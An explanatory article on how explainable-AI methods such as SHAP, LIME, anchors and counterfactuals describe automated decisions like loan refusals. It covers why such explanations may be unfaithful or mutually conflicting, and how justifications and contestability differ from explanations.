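# Contestable AI and Explainable AI: What a Right to Challenge Adds to an Explanation

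## Automated decisions and the explanations offered for them

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research into methods that describe how an AI model works or why it gave a particular output. Contestable AI is a younger and smaller field that also aims to let people challenge what a system has decided about them, and to ensure that a successful challenge changes the decision. Banks, employers, schools and public agencies use models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a social benefit, and whether a student cheated in an exam. People turned down by such a system usually cannot see why. Both fields respond to this situation.

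Many researchers have hoped that explanations would serve both aims, since a person who understands a decision seems better able to challenge a wrong one. How much an explanation helps depends on what it contains, and the best-known kinds contain rather different things.

### How a model refuses a loan

A lender cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it works from features, which are items of recorded information such as income, employment, existing debt and past defaults. A training algorithm fits a model to the records of earlier borrowers. The model then uses a new applicant's features to calculate a score, which is the estimated probability that she will default. If the score is above a threshold, the lender refuses the loan. The applicant is called the decision subject, and the lender, which uses the model and is responsible for the result, is called the decision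 maker.

The lender chooses the threshold. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes this choice as an ethical decision about how much risk of error to accept. Lowering the threshold makes the lender turn away more people who would have repaid, while raising it means lending to more people who will not. Some errors remain at any threshold because an applicant's features only correlate with whether she will repay. An applicant with a high salary and little debt can still lose her job next month and default.

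In a credit example from *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026), an applicant earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job and has defaulted twice in the recent past.

| | Contribution to the risk score |
|---|---|
| Base score | 0.4 |
| Low income | +0.2 |
| Two recent defaults | +0.3 |
| Stable job | −0.1 |
| Total | 0.8 |

Tajouri and colleagues represent the threshold with a symbol rather than a number. If it is 0.6, the lender refuses the applicant. If it is 0.85, the lender approves her loan using the same model and data. They also point out that most such systems only produce a recommendation, which a loan officer can follow or ignore. The outcome still matters just as much to the applicant.

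### Four explanations of one refusal

The table shows the kind of contributions that SHAP produces. Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented this method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, basing it on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The base score is the model's expected output when nothing is known about the applicant. SHAP assigns each feature part of the difference between the base score and her actual score.

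The difficulty is that a feature's effect depends on which other features the model already has. Suppose that her low income alone would raise the expected score from 0.4 to 0.5, that her defaults alone would raise it to 0.6, and that both together would raise it to 0.9. Income is then worth 0.1 if it enters before the defaults and 0.3 if it enters after them. Three features can enter in six different orders, and income comes before the defaults in half of them, so SHAP credits income with the average, 0.2. The defaults are worth 0.2 or 0.4 and receive 0.3. The stable job takes off 0.1 wherever it enters. In general, the contribution of feature *i* is

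$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the expected score given only the features in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only additive way of dividing the score that meets three conditions: the contributions add up exactly to the model's output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters more or just as much. Calculating the exact sum takes a lot of computation because the number of groups doubles with every feature and passes a million at twenty. Programs therefore estimate it from samples, often assuming that the features are independent,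 even though features such as income and job stability are not.

A SHAP contribution is an average over states of partial information, so subtracting the 0.3 for the defaults does not establish what the same woman would score with a clean record. The subtraction gives 0.5, which is under the threshold, but nobody has yet run the model on her data with the defaults removed.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is designed to explain the decisions of any classifier without looking inside it. For a refused loan applicant, LIME would generate many imaginary applicants by altering her record, perhaps one with an income of 950 and a single default, another with 700 and three. It runs the model on each of them and records the scores. It then weights the imaginary applicants by how closely they resemble her and fits a simple linear formula to the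 scores, with a cap on the number of features. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For another refused applicant, Tajouri and colleagues give an example with coefficients of 0.7 for recent defaults, −0.3 for income and 0.2 for age. For applicants similar to that one, more defaults raise the estimated risk and more income lowers it.

The formula describes the model only in the neighbourhood where the program fitted it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that if the model bends sharply even close to the case in hand, there may be no straight-line formula that describes it faithfully. Their demonstrations show that they had in mind uses such as helping a developer find faults in a model before putting it to work. One classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages kept back from training, but LIME showed that it relied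 on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion.

A reader who sees a slope cannot easily tell how far from the original case it still applies. *Anchors* (2018), by the same three researchers, addresses this problem by giving the explanation as an if-then rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that the person meets and that almost always fix the model's output, whatever the values of the other features. The loan applicant's rule might be "if monthly income is under 1,000 and there is more than one recent default, refuse." Her stable job is left out because changing it would hardly ever change the result.

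An anchor's precision is the share of altered cases satisfying the rule that get the same output as the original. Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least 0.95 in their examples. Its coverage is the share of all altered cases to which the rule applies, and among rules that are precise enough, they prefer the one with the widest coverage. In its basic form, the search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, testing candidates on sampled cases until the precision is high enough. For a model trained on data from the Lending Club website, a FICO credit score of 649 or less was sufficient for the output "Bad Loan". This rule describes the model's behaviour and does not establish whether 649 is a sensible cutoff for lending.

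A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different. The standard illustration, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, concerns someone who was refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. To find such a statement, a program looks for an altered record *x′* that brings the model's output *f(x′)* to a target *y′* while staying as close as possible to the real record *x*. It does so by minimising

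$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

and raising λ, the weight on reaching the target, until the output is near enough. The distance *d* adds up the changes in all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies across the population. This form of distance favours answers that alter few features and leave the rest alone, which makes them easier to communicate. For the refused applicant the result could be the sentence that Tajouri and colleagues write for their lender: with a monthly income of at least 1,200 and no defaults in the past year, she would have been approved.

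The choice of distance can affect whether the changes an explanation proposes are possible. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the smallest changes to these inputs that would bring each prediction to the average. With a plain squared distance, one student with a grade average of 3.7 would have needed an impossible grade average of −1.6. Scaling each feature by its spread changed the proposal to a grade average of 3.5 and a much lower exam score. The search also proposed fractional values for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1, until the researchers restricted it to those two values.

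A model usually has many counterfactuals for the same person, and Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several. The nearest one may require a change that the person cannot make, while she could achieve another that is slightly further away.

### What an explanation covers

SHAP contributions, LIME slopes, anchors and counterfactuals are all local explanations, meaning that each concerns one output for one person. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across everybody. One can build it from local explanations, for instance by averaging the size of each feature's SHAP contributions over many applicants. In the example of Tajouri and colleagues, recent defaults have the highest average, at 0.55, followed by income at 0.35 and job at 0.22. An auditor might want this ranking, but it does not explain the decision about the refused applicant, for whom recent defaults contributed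 0.3.

The four methods are also usually post-hoc, meaning that they are applied after training to a model that people cannot read directly. The alternative is a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. Tajouri and colleagues give a linear example, in which the score is 0.5 times recent defaults, minus 0.2 times income, minus 0.3 times credit history. Anyone with the inputs can recompute the score, and the formula is the explanation of how the lender reached it.

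People usually justify using less readable models on grounds of accuracy, since the methods that predict best are often the hardest to read. That justification is weaker for lending than for tasks such as image recognition. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2024) notes that finance works largely with tables of data, and that some scholars see only marginal gains from opaque models over classical ones, though others dispute this.

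### Where explainable AI came from

Early AI programs were easier to explain because they drew inferences from rules that people could more or less read, so a program could print the steps it had taken. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) noted that these systems were expensive to build and too brittle for the real world in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that brought the abbreviation into wide use. Machine learning worked far better, but its models were much harder to follow. DARPA therefore asked for techniques that would let people understand these models, trust them to the right degree and manage them. It cited LIME, first posted a few months before, as an example of a promising direction.

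DARPA had the systems' users in mind, such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm has flagged some activity for further investigation. In its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), DARPA told applicants that the user would be an expert in the subject, and that an explanation need not persuade, only provide "an understandable rationale for the machine's decision". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides by the programme's manager, lists the questions such a user would ask, ending with "How do I correct an error?" An analyst who spots an error can disregard the recommendation, but a loan applicant who spots one still has to get the lender to act.

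Wachter and colleagues argued from the applicant's perspective that an explanation should help her act. It should help her understand the decision, give her grounds for contesting it, and show her what to change to get a better result in future. They argued that counterfactuals could do all three without requiring a company to reveal the inside of its model or the public to understand it.

Wachter and colleagues argue that a counterfactual explanation helps people contest a decision by showing them which data to check. An institution may hold tens of thousands of items about a person, and someone who suspects a mistake but does not know which items counted would have to check them all. If a refused loan applicant learns that she would have been approved without her two recorded defaults, she can check those first, and she may find that one belongs to a stranger with the same name. If the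 data are correct and a challenge would probably fail, she can use the same explanation to decide what to change. Wachter and colleagues also suggest that lenders could bind themselves by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period.

They also noted that a counterfactual may be insufficient where people need to understand how a system works or why it made a decision, and that it supplies no statistical evidence of bias. It can reveal some unequal treatment. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which showed that the network's output depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part.

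Research on advice about what to change next time grew into a large literature called algorithmic recourse. Work on contestability developed alongside it from about 2017, when Hirsch and colleagues published an early study of designing systems that people can contest. In 2019 Australia made contestability one of eight principles in its AI ethics framework, and European data protection law includes a right to contest certain automated decisions. Technical work on contestability lagged behind, which Freiesleben and colleagues attribute mainly to the lack of a clear formal definition, though they also observe that decision makers have little reason to give people evidence to use against them.

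They observe that the 2017 paper gave reasons why counterfactuals could help people contest decisions, but did not establish when a challenge based on one should succeed. The refused applicant can now obtain a breakdown of her 0.8 score, a local formula, a rule and a list of changes that would have got her the loan, but it is unclear whether any of these would get a wrong refusal reversed.

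## Describing how a model works and justifying what it decides

Suppose the lender gives the refused applicant the model's code, the records of earlier borrowers and the threshold, and she recomputes her score of 0.8. She can see that her two recent defaults added 0.3, and that past borrowers with recent defaults failed to repay more often than others. She now has a complete description of how the model produced her score, but she still does not know whether two defaults should weigh so heavily in deciding who gets a loan.

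An explanation here is an account of how an output came about, while a justification gives reasons why the decision is right, or at least acceptable. For Tajouri and colleagues, explaining means reporting what actually happened in the process, and justifying means offering reasons that the affected person can find reasonable. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey article that draws the same distinction and adds that a justification may or may not include an account of how the decision was made. The same statement can sometimes both explain and justify. If a lender's written policy is to refuse anyone with two defaults in the past year, and a loan officer applied it, citing the policy explains the refusal and begins to justify it.

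The refusal rests on several claims that the applicant could dispute. The defaults must be hers, and recent defaults must predict future ones among people in her position, not only among borrowers in general. The lender must be entitled to act on such predictions, and its threshold must be defensible. Nothing else about her should outweigh these considerations. The contribution of 0.3 does not establish any of these claims.

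Tajouri and colleagues imagine an applicant who argues from personal circumstances. The defaults came from a short illness, and the applicant has since repaid every debt on time. The lender replies that its rule generalises from expert knowledge, concedes that the generalisation may not hold in this case, and offers a review. The model in the running example uses the number of defaults but not their cause, so even a perfectly accurate explanation of its output would not include the illness.

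Writers on law and governance have applied the distinction to the same tools. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that feature contributions from LIME or SHAP do not automatically amount to a legal or ethical justification. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), using credit scoring as its example, cites European guidelines under which decision makers should explain why the categories of data they use are relevant. A list of contributions cannot provide that explanation, because it takes the categories as given.

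### Reasons that the recipient could accept

Tajouri and colleagues write a sample justification for the lender in their example. The explanation alone tells the applicant that her income is below the level needed to cover the instalments safely. She could then ask who set that level. The justification adds that the credit policy exists to protect applicants from debts they cannot bear, that the level comes from statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and that people whose income is close to it can get a different product or a reassessment. They argue that a reasonable person could accept these reasons while disagreeing with the outcome. However, the lender could send the same justification to everyone it turns down. It gives reasons for having an income requirement but does little to show that the requirement should have stopped this applicant.

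Henin and Le Métayer, who built a system for contesting algorithmic decisions, hold that a justification must refer to an outside norm, such as a law or an ethical principle. Tajouri and colleagues consider the norm optional, but think a justification must seek the recipient's agreement through argument. They take this from the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who held that no argument is binding in itself and that its force depends on whether the audience has reason to accept it. They also derive four models from the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished several kinds of rational action. Each model can serve to explain or to justify.

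| Model | Used to explain | Used to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A correct account of how the algorithm works | The algorithm meets scientific and technical standards |
| Norm-oriented | The legal or moral norms that shaped the design | The result complies with a norm, whether or not the designers had it in mind |
| Expressive | The values that the designers actually built in | Values that the recipient shares |
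| Communicative | Discussion that helps the recipient understand the system | Discussion that tests whether the decision is well founded |

The paper applies the four models to university admissions in France. School leavers apply through a national platform called Parcoursup, and applicants to master's programmes use another, Monmaster. Parcoursup replaced an older platform in 2018, after France's highest administrative court found no legal basis for the lotteries that oversubscribed courses had used to choose between equally good candidates. Parcoursup uses the Gale–Shapley algorithm, a well-studied procedure for matching two groups according to their preferences. Each university still applies its own academic criteria, some by hand and some with a local algorithm. Rejected candidates lodge about 23,000 appeals a year with the regional education authorities.

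The official answers mostly do not address what these candidates are asking. Technical support deals with the design of the algorithm, while applicants want to know whether a given course is a sensible choice for them. The ministry defends the platform as lawful, which few candidates dispute. Its legal argument does not address their belief that a good student deserves a place on the course of her choice. Many also want to put their case to a person. A single department can receive 500 to 1,000 direct requests a year, and universities often respond with standard letters.

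According to a 2024 book by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie, on which Tajouri and colleagues draw, regulations forbid master's programmes to select on grades, but the director of one law programme said that selection is in practice based on them. Monmaster then records that a refused candidate's level was "satisfactory", while those admitted were rated "excellent". One woman with a respectable record was refused a place on a master's in notarial law and felt that nobody had considered her career plan or her internships in the profession. If grades decided her case too, arguing about her internships would not have addressed the criterion that kept her out. An accurate explanation would then have been more useful to her than any justification, because it would have revealed a criterion that the rules forbid.

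The study relies on other people's interviews and surveys, which support the claim that rejected applicants wanted reasons they did not get. It is still unknown whether better reasons would have satisfied them. Tajouri and colleagues also concede that French universities lack the staff for the dialogue they recommend.

### Justifications written to be argued with

In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) discuss what such reasons should contain in practice. They define a justification as a description of the norms and values that guide an institution in using a system, and they exclude texts that a program generates to rationalise a single output. They start from the psychological claim that people tend to see a decision system as carrying out the intentions of the institution behind it, and so want to know what the institution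 was trying to achieve and whether they agree with it.

They propose that a justification should be normative, argumentative, challengeable and relational. A normative justification deals with values and purposes rather than technical matters such as features and weights. An argumentative one must present the views of several parties, including views against the system. A challengeable one invites opposition instead of claiming authority. A relational one suits the relationship between the institution and the reader, much as a good explanation suits the reader's knowledge.

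Kolářová and Schmude use the example of a system that the Austrian employment service, AMS, planned to use to rate how employable each jobseeker was. Counsellors would have used the rating in deciding what support to offer. Deployment stopped in 2020, though comparable systems are in use elsewhere in Europe. Kolářová and Schmude designed two information sheets for the system. One covers whether a wrong classification can harm the people concerned, with arguments on both sides. The other lists the ethical principles that, according to the institution, guided the development. They suggest a further sheet on whether the system met those principles, without which jobseekers would have only the institution's own account of what it intended.

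Both sheets concern the system as a whole. Kolářová and Schmude call this a global justification, as opposed to a local one, which would defend the result for a particular person. A woman whom the system rated as a poor prospect could learn from the sheets that misclassification is a real danger, and perhaps decide to speak to a supervisor, but she would not find a reason for her own rating. Kolářová and Schmude claim that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they know the values behind them, and cite a food donation system whose designers let the affected groups set the priorities. Acceptance rose even among people who lost out on a particular delivery. However, those people had helped to choose the values, and a jobseeker who reads about somebody else's choice is in a weaker position. Kolářová and Schmude leave to future research how justifications affect people who want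 to contest a decision.

### Good reasons and actual causes

Kolářová and Schmude want justifications alongside explanations. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) would replace explanations with justifications wherever a model is too complex to interpret. They borrow the distinction between motivating and normative reasons from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what moved somebody to act, and a normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has a bloodborne disease and donates blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it and notify him. This motivating reason explains his donation but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

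They argue that LIME and SHAP are presented as giving the equivalent of a motivating reason but fail to give one, because a simple formula fitted after the decision does not reveal what happened inside the model. Researchers have also measured how inaccurate such explanations can be. The methods do not give normative reasons either, since the fitting procedure does not track what is morally relevant.

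Babic and colleagues give the example of Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. An adequate justification would compare him with other patients on how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many years of good health he could expect from it. It might also include a commitment never to count race, whatever the consequences. If the queue put fifty white patients in their fifties and in poor health ahead of fifty black patients in their twenties and in good health, it would be hard to see how anyone could justify Tom's place in it, and an accurate description of the algorithm's calculations would not help.

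Babic and colleagues make a similar case about trust. People have relied on paracetamol for decades, although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Their confidence comes from clinical trials and the institutions that oversee medicines. By contrast, a simple, fully transparent algorithm for organ donation could weigh all the proper factors but cut a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood it would trust it less. Understanding is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust an opaque model if it is both reliable and justifiable.

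On this view, justifications also help people challenge decisions, because a decision maker who has to state a reason gives others something to dispute. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and turns out to refuse black patients four times as often as white ones. If the white patients really are sicker, the policy may be justified. If the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in black patients, the aim of treating the sickest first no longer justifies the refusals. Stating that aim opens the decision to criticism, but finding out which possibility is true still takes an explanation, because somebody has to investigate how the measure works and where it goes wrong.

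Babic and colleagues disagree with Tajouri and colleagues about what makes a justification good. Babic and colleagues deny that agreement is enough, since slavery was wrong however many people approved of it. Tajouri and colleagues look for acceptance after reasoned deliberation, which is a stricter test than persuasion but still leaves the recipient to decide whether the justification is good. The difference matters to anyone reviewing a challenge. An applicant may accept a bad reason because it sounds responsible, or reject a good one because she badly needed the money. The reviewer therefore has to assess the reason itself and can treat her reaction as evidence at most.

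### Defending one decision and defending the use of a model

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" in a different sense, to mean an institution's defence of using a model at all, for everyone it might affect. This defence has an epistemic part, which concerns whether the model's outputs are reliable, and a moral part, which covers matters such as fairness, legitimacy and privacy. Experts do the testing, and the public is entitled to an assurance that they have done it properly. The burden of proof falls on developers and decision makers, whereas a person who contests a single decision has to find the error herself. Huang and Grote acknowledge that Dishaw, another philosopher, disagrees and holds that the justification of an algorithmic decision must convey the reasons for that particular decision.

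It is safest to distinguish justifying a decision from justifying a model's deployment, because either can succeed when the other fails. A lender may have excellent grounds for using its model and still refuse a woman a loan because her credit file wrongly includes a stranger's default. Conversely, a model that nobody should use will sometimes refuse a person whom any careful lender would refuse.

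In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk focuses on how governments use AI and argues that citizens gain more from a defence of the whole system than from explanations of single results. Pamuk lists five things a government could justify: the outcome in an individual case, the decision rule, the choice of what the system should optimise, how its designers trained it to do so, and its effects on society. Counterfactuals and technical transparency concern the first two. Pamuk wants officials to defend the other three in public, in terms that people without technical training can understand and dispute.

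The British A-level results of 2020 are Pamuk's strongest case. After cancelling the exams because of the pandemic, the government used an algorithm to assign grades based on each school's past results and its students' rank order. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools had the biggest reductions. A counterfactual would have been useless to them, since they could not go back and improve their rankings. But the government did state its aims, which were to limit grade inflation and keep the results in line with earlier years, and people could connect these aims to who had lost out. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned. Pamuk points out that the algorithm had not broken any law on discrimination or due process, but the public judged it by a political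 standard of fairness.

The child welfare department in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model that estimates the risk of maltreatment for each child referred to it. The county published its methods and much of its data, and commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study. Experts have used this material to reach conflicting conclusions about whether the tool is biased against black families or the poor. According to Pamuk, officials never publicly defended the design's aims and compromises to the families most affected, so this openness produced only a debate among specialists.

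These examples are good evidence that disclosure alone does not hold a government to account, but they are less relevant to someone with an isolated complaint. The A-level students had a common grievance and could protest together. The loan applicant with a stranger's default on her file might find the lender's general policy reasonable, but she needs someone to look at her record.

### When a track record is the only reason

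A bank could object that it owes nobody further reasons if it has tested its model on many thousands of borrowers and the predictions have held up. Doctors prescribe paracetamol on the same basis. Huang and Grote agree that reliability is a matter of past performance, whether or not anyone can see inside the model.

But past performance is a guide only if the test sample is large enough and future applicants resemble the people in it. Models that do well in testing can fail in use because circumstances have changed or because they relied on an accidental pattern in the data. Lenders have a further difficulty, since they never observe whether the people they refuse would have repaid. A model can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention a health care system that used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed, but a model can predict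 costs very well without measuring need.

Suppose a lender uses an accurate model that no one can interpret, and it refuses 100 applicants, 90 of whom would have defaulted. The lender has a good reason to refuse each applicant, but it is the same reason for all of them, including the ten who would have repaid. One applicant shows that her past defaults came from an illness and that she has paid on time ever since. She can accept the 90% figure and still argue that she is one of the ten. Repeating the figure does not answer her, because it does not take her evidence into account. The lender has to consider whether that evidence makes her a better risk than the others, and for that it needs reasons specific to her.

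The track record therefore does much to justify deployment, and creates a presumption in favour of each decision. How much more an institution owes depends on the stakes. Babic and colleagues would not require justifications for individual predictions in high-frequency trading, but think them particularly important where a decision is sensitive or allocates something scarce. For cases in between, they suggest that people could apply for a justification instead of receiving one automatically.

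### Reasons supplied after the fact

The other objection is that a clever institution can justify almost anything. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company that automatically rejects job applicants who live outside one wealthy neighbourhood. The company says it hires locally to support the area's economy and strengthen community ties. This reason sounds public-spirited but may conceal a wish to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. Babic and colleagues also acknowledge this danger. They say that if a justification serves only to placate people and suppress criticism, that is a poor argument for having one.

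They nevertheless defend reasons that somebody supplies after the decision, by analogy with appeals in American federal courts. Appeal judges assess whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound. Unless there is evidence of something like a bribe, they do not try to discover what moved the judge, who may sympathise with prosecutors or may not know her own mind. Similarly, a refusal can be correct even if the model reached it in a way that no one would offer as a reason. Whether it is fair to demand more insight into a model than into a human mind is a separate dispute.

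The comparison works for deciding whether this applicant should have got this loan. If two recent defaults are sufficient grounds for refusing her, she has no claim to the money, even if the model's output really depended on her postcode. The comparison works less well for deciding whether the lender treats people alike. Suppose the lender approves applicants with two defaults who live in richer districts. Every refusal letter might then give a respectable reason that is not the lender's actual rule. She could not discover this from her own letter. Someone would have to compare many decisions, or rerun the model on her data with a different postcode, which is a way of explaining the model. A court's published reasons also affect later cases, whereas a lender is not bound by its letter unless somebody holds it to what it wrote.

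Babic and colleagues offer a partial answer: a justification should cover the process over time as well as the result. They criticise a hospital that switches halfway from treating the sickest patients to treating the poorest, even though each policy might be defensible alone. They also want people rather than programs to do the moral reasoning. But people can rationalise too, and an outsider has to check consistency against what the institution did. Kolářová and Schmude conclude more cautiously that justifications without supporting explanations can satisfy their readers while hiding a discriminatory system, so decision subjects need both.

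An institution that writes down its rule and its evidence when it decides has less room to invent a better reason later. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) treats such a record as a precondition for contesting a decision, because nobody can contest a rule or an input that the institution did not record. The paper adds that a record does not give anyone a right to contest the decision, or a procedure for doing so.

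## Explanations that are given but cannot be relied on

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that the main reason was her low income. The explanation is clear and sounds plausible, so she spends months looking for better-paid work. If the model relied mostly on her two recorded defaults, she has been working on the wrong problem and hasn't checked whether both defaults were hers.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model did. Readers cannot judge it from the explanation alone, because a false explanation can be as clear as a true one. Longo and colleagues report the criticism that comprehensibility often comes before faithfulness in XAI, and the view that this is usually acceptable unless someone urgently needs the full account. A person deciding whether to challenge a refusal may well have that need.

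Measuring faithfulness is difficult even for specialists. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) describes two approaches. One compares the explanation with the true importance of each feature, which researchers rarely know for a model in real use. The other removes the features that the explanation ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much worse it performs. This requires access to the model and its training data, which an applicant does not have. Much of the evidence about faithfulness is therefore indirect, and comes from cases where explanations conflict or stay the same when the model changes.

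### A simple account of a complicated model

LIME's straight-line formula can be wrong even in the neighbourhood where the program fitted it. Suppose the lender's model gives people like her a risk score of 0.6 if they earn less than 1,000 euros a month and 0.4 otherwise. She earns 900. If LIME tries incomes of 700, 800, 900, 1,000 and 1,100 and weights them equally, the best-fitting line falls by 0.06 for every extra 100 euros. If it tries only incomes between 850 and 950, the line is flat.

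She could therefore conclude either that any extra income helps or that income makes no difference. In fact, a raise of 80 euros would leave her score unchanged, while a raise of 100 would reduce it by 0.2. Researchers have developed better ways to set the width of the neighbourhood, but a straight line still cannot describe a step in the score.

SHAP has a different limitation. It measures the applicant's score against the average, so its contributions depend on how the model treats everyone else. Suppose two models use only income, and equal numbers of applicants earn each of four amounts.

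| Monthly income | Risk score, model A | Risk score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1,200 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,500 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,800 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both models give her a score of 0.6, which is 0.2 above the average, and SHAP attributes the whole difference to her income. Earning 1,200 would lower her risk score under model A but raise it under model B. The contribution of 0.2 is correct for both models, so she cannot tell from it which one produced her score.

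Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some explanation methods, including SHAP, may do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a small rise in one feature would raise the model's output. The result covers methods whose feature contributions add up to the model's output and whose explanation of two models added together is the sum of their separate explanations. It holds when the model can take sufficiently varied shapes, as neural networks can. Running the model repeatedly with changed inputs can answer these questions more reliably. The theorem does not imply that SHAP usually misleads people.

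Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a classifier on breast cancer data and reached 96% accuracy. They then trained the same classifier on random labels, so that it had nothing real to learn. The SHAP explanations for the two were hard to tell apart. This is only one dataset, and the second classifier would have failed any ordinary accuracy test. But a patient who received only the explanation would have had no sign that the model was worthless.

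### Different methods, different reasons

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and the results often conflict. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 of them at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often run into conflicting results. One recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy made refusal more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another.

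Nearly all the interviewees thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since LIME produces slopes and SHAP produces shares of a score. They looked at which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each pushed the result up or down. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. The simplest is the fraction of top features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|T_k(E_a) \cap T_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

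Here *T<sub>k</sub>(E)* is the set of *k* features that explanation *E* weights most heavily. Rank agreement is stricter and counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If SHAP's top three features for the applicant are defaults, income and job, in that order, and LIME's are income, defaults and age, then feature agreement is two thirds, rank agreement is zero, and she gets a different main reason from each method.

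Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods: LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. In one test, they explained a neural network trained on data about 4,937 criminal defendants, whom an American risk tool called COMPAS had rated as likely or unlikely to reoffend. Ten of the fifteen pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

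Disagreement was generally stronger for a set of 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty features each than for the COMPAS data, which have only seven, perhaps because a longer list leaves more room for differences. Disagreement was stronger still for a model that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the complexity of the model, because the methods' approximations then err in different ways.

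LIME and SHAP could rank an applicant's features differently and both be correct, because they answer different questions. LIME estimates how the score changes near the applicant, while SHAP compares her with a reference population. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods measure different things, but argue that this is the problem, since there is no mathematically unique way to divide responsibility for a complicated model's output among its features. A lender who writes that low income was the main reason would not normally mention which question the method answered.

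Professionals also lack a good way to settle such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, a preference that might reflect its popularity just as easily as its accuracy.

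*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes to address the conflict by making agreement between explanation methods one of the model's training goals. This could spare an applicant from receiving different reasons depending on the lender's software. However, it changes the model to produce that agreement, and two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

### When the explainer has a stake in the answer

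A developer looking for bugs can benefit from several conflicting explanations, because each may reveal a different fault. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context, in which the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want the same thing. A loan refusal is an adversarial context, because the applicant wants grounds for a challenge and the lender would prefer not to provide them. If several explanation methods are accepted, the lender can use the one whose answer is least likely to lead to a challenge.

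Besides the method, the lender can choose the reference population with which SHAP compares the applicant. Measured against all applicants, her low income adds 0.2 to her score. Measured against only people with the same income, it adds nothing, and SHAP divides the difference between her score and that group's average score among her other features. The model and its decision are the same in both cases. Bordt and colleagues constructed an example with two population groups in which switching the reference data moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another. They see no obvious rule for deciding which population a lender should use.

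Explanations also depend on the choice of model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on a diabetes dataset. The models had comparable accuracy and agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even for a patient on whom they agreed. A lender choosing between two such models would also be choosing which reasons to give, and an outsider would struggle to argue that either choice was improper. Other researchers have shown that whoever controls a model can also manipulate its explanations.

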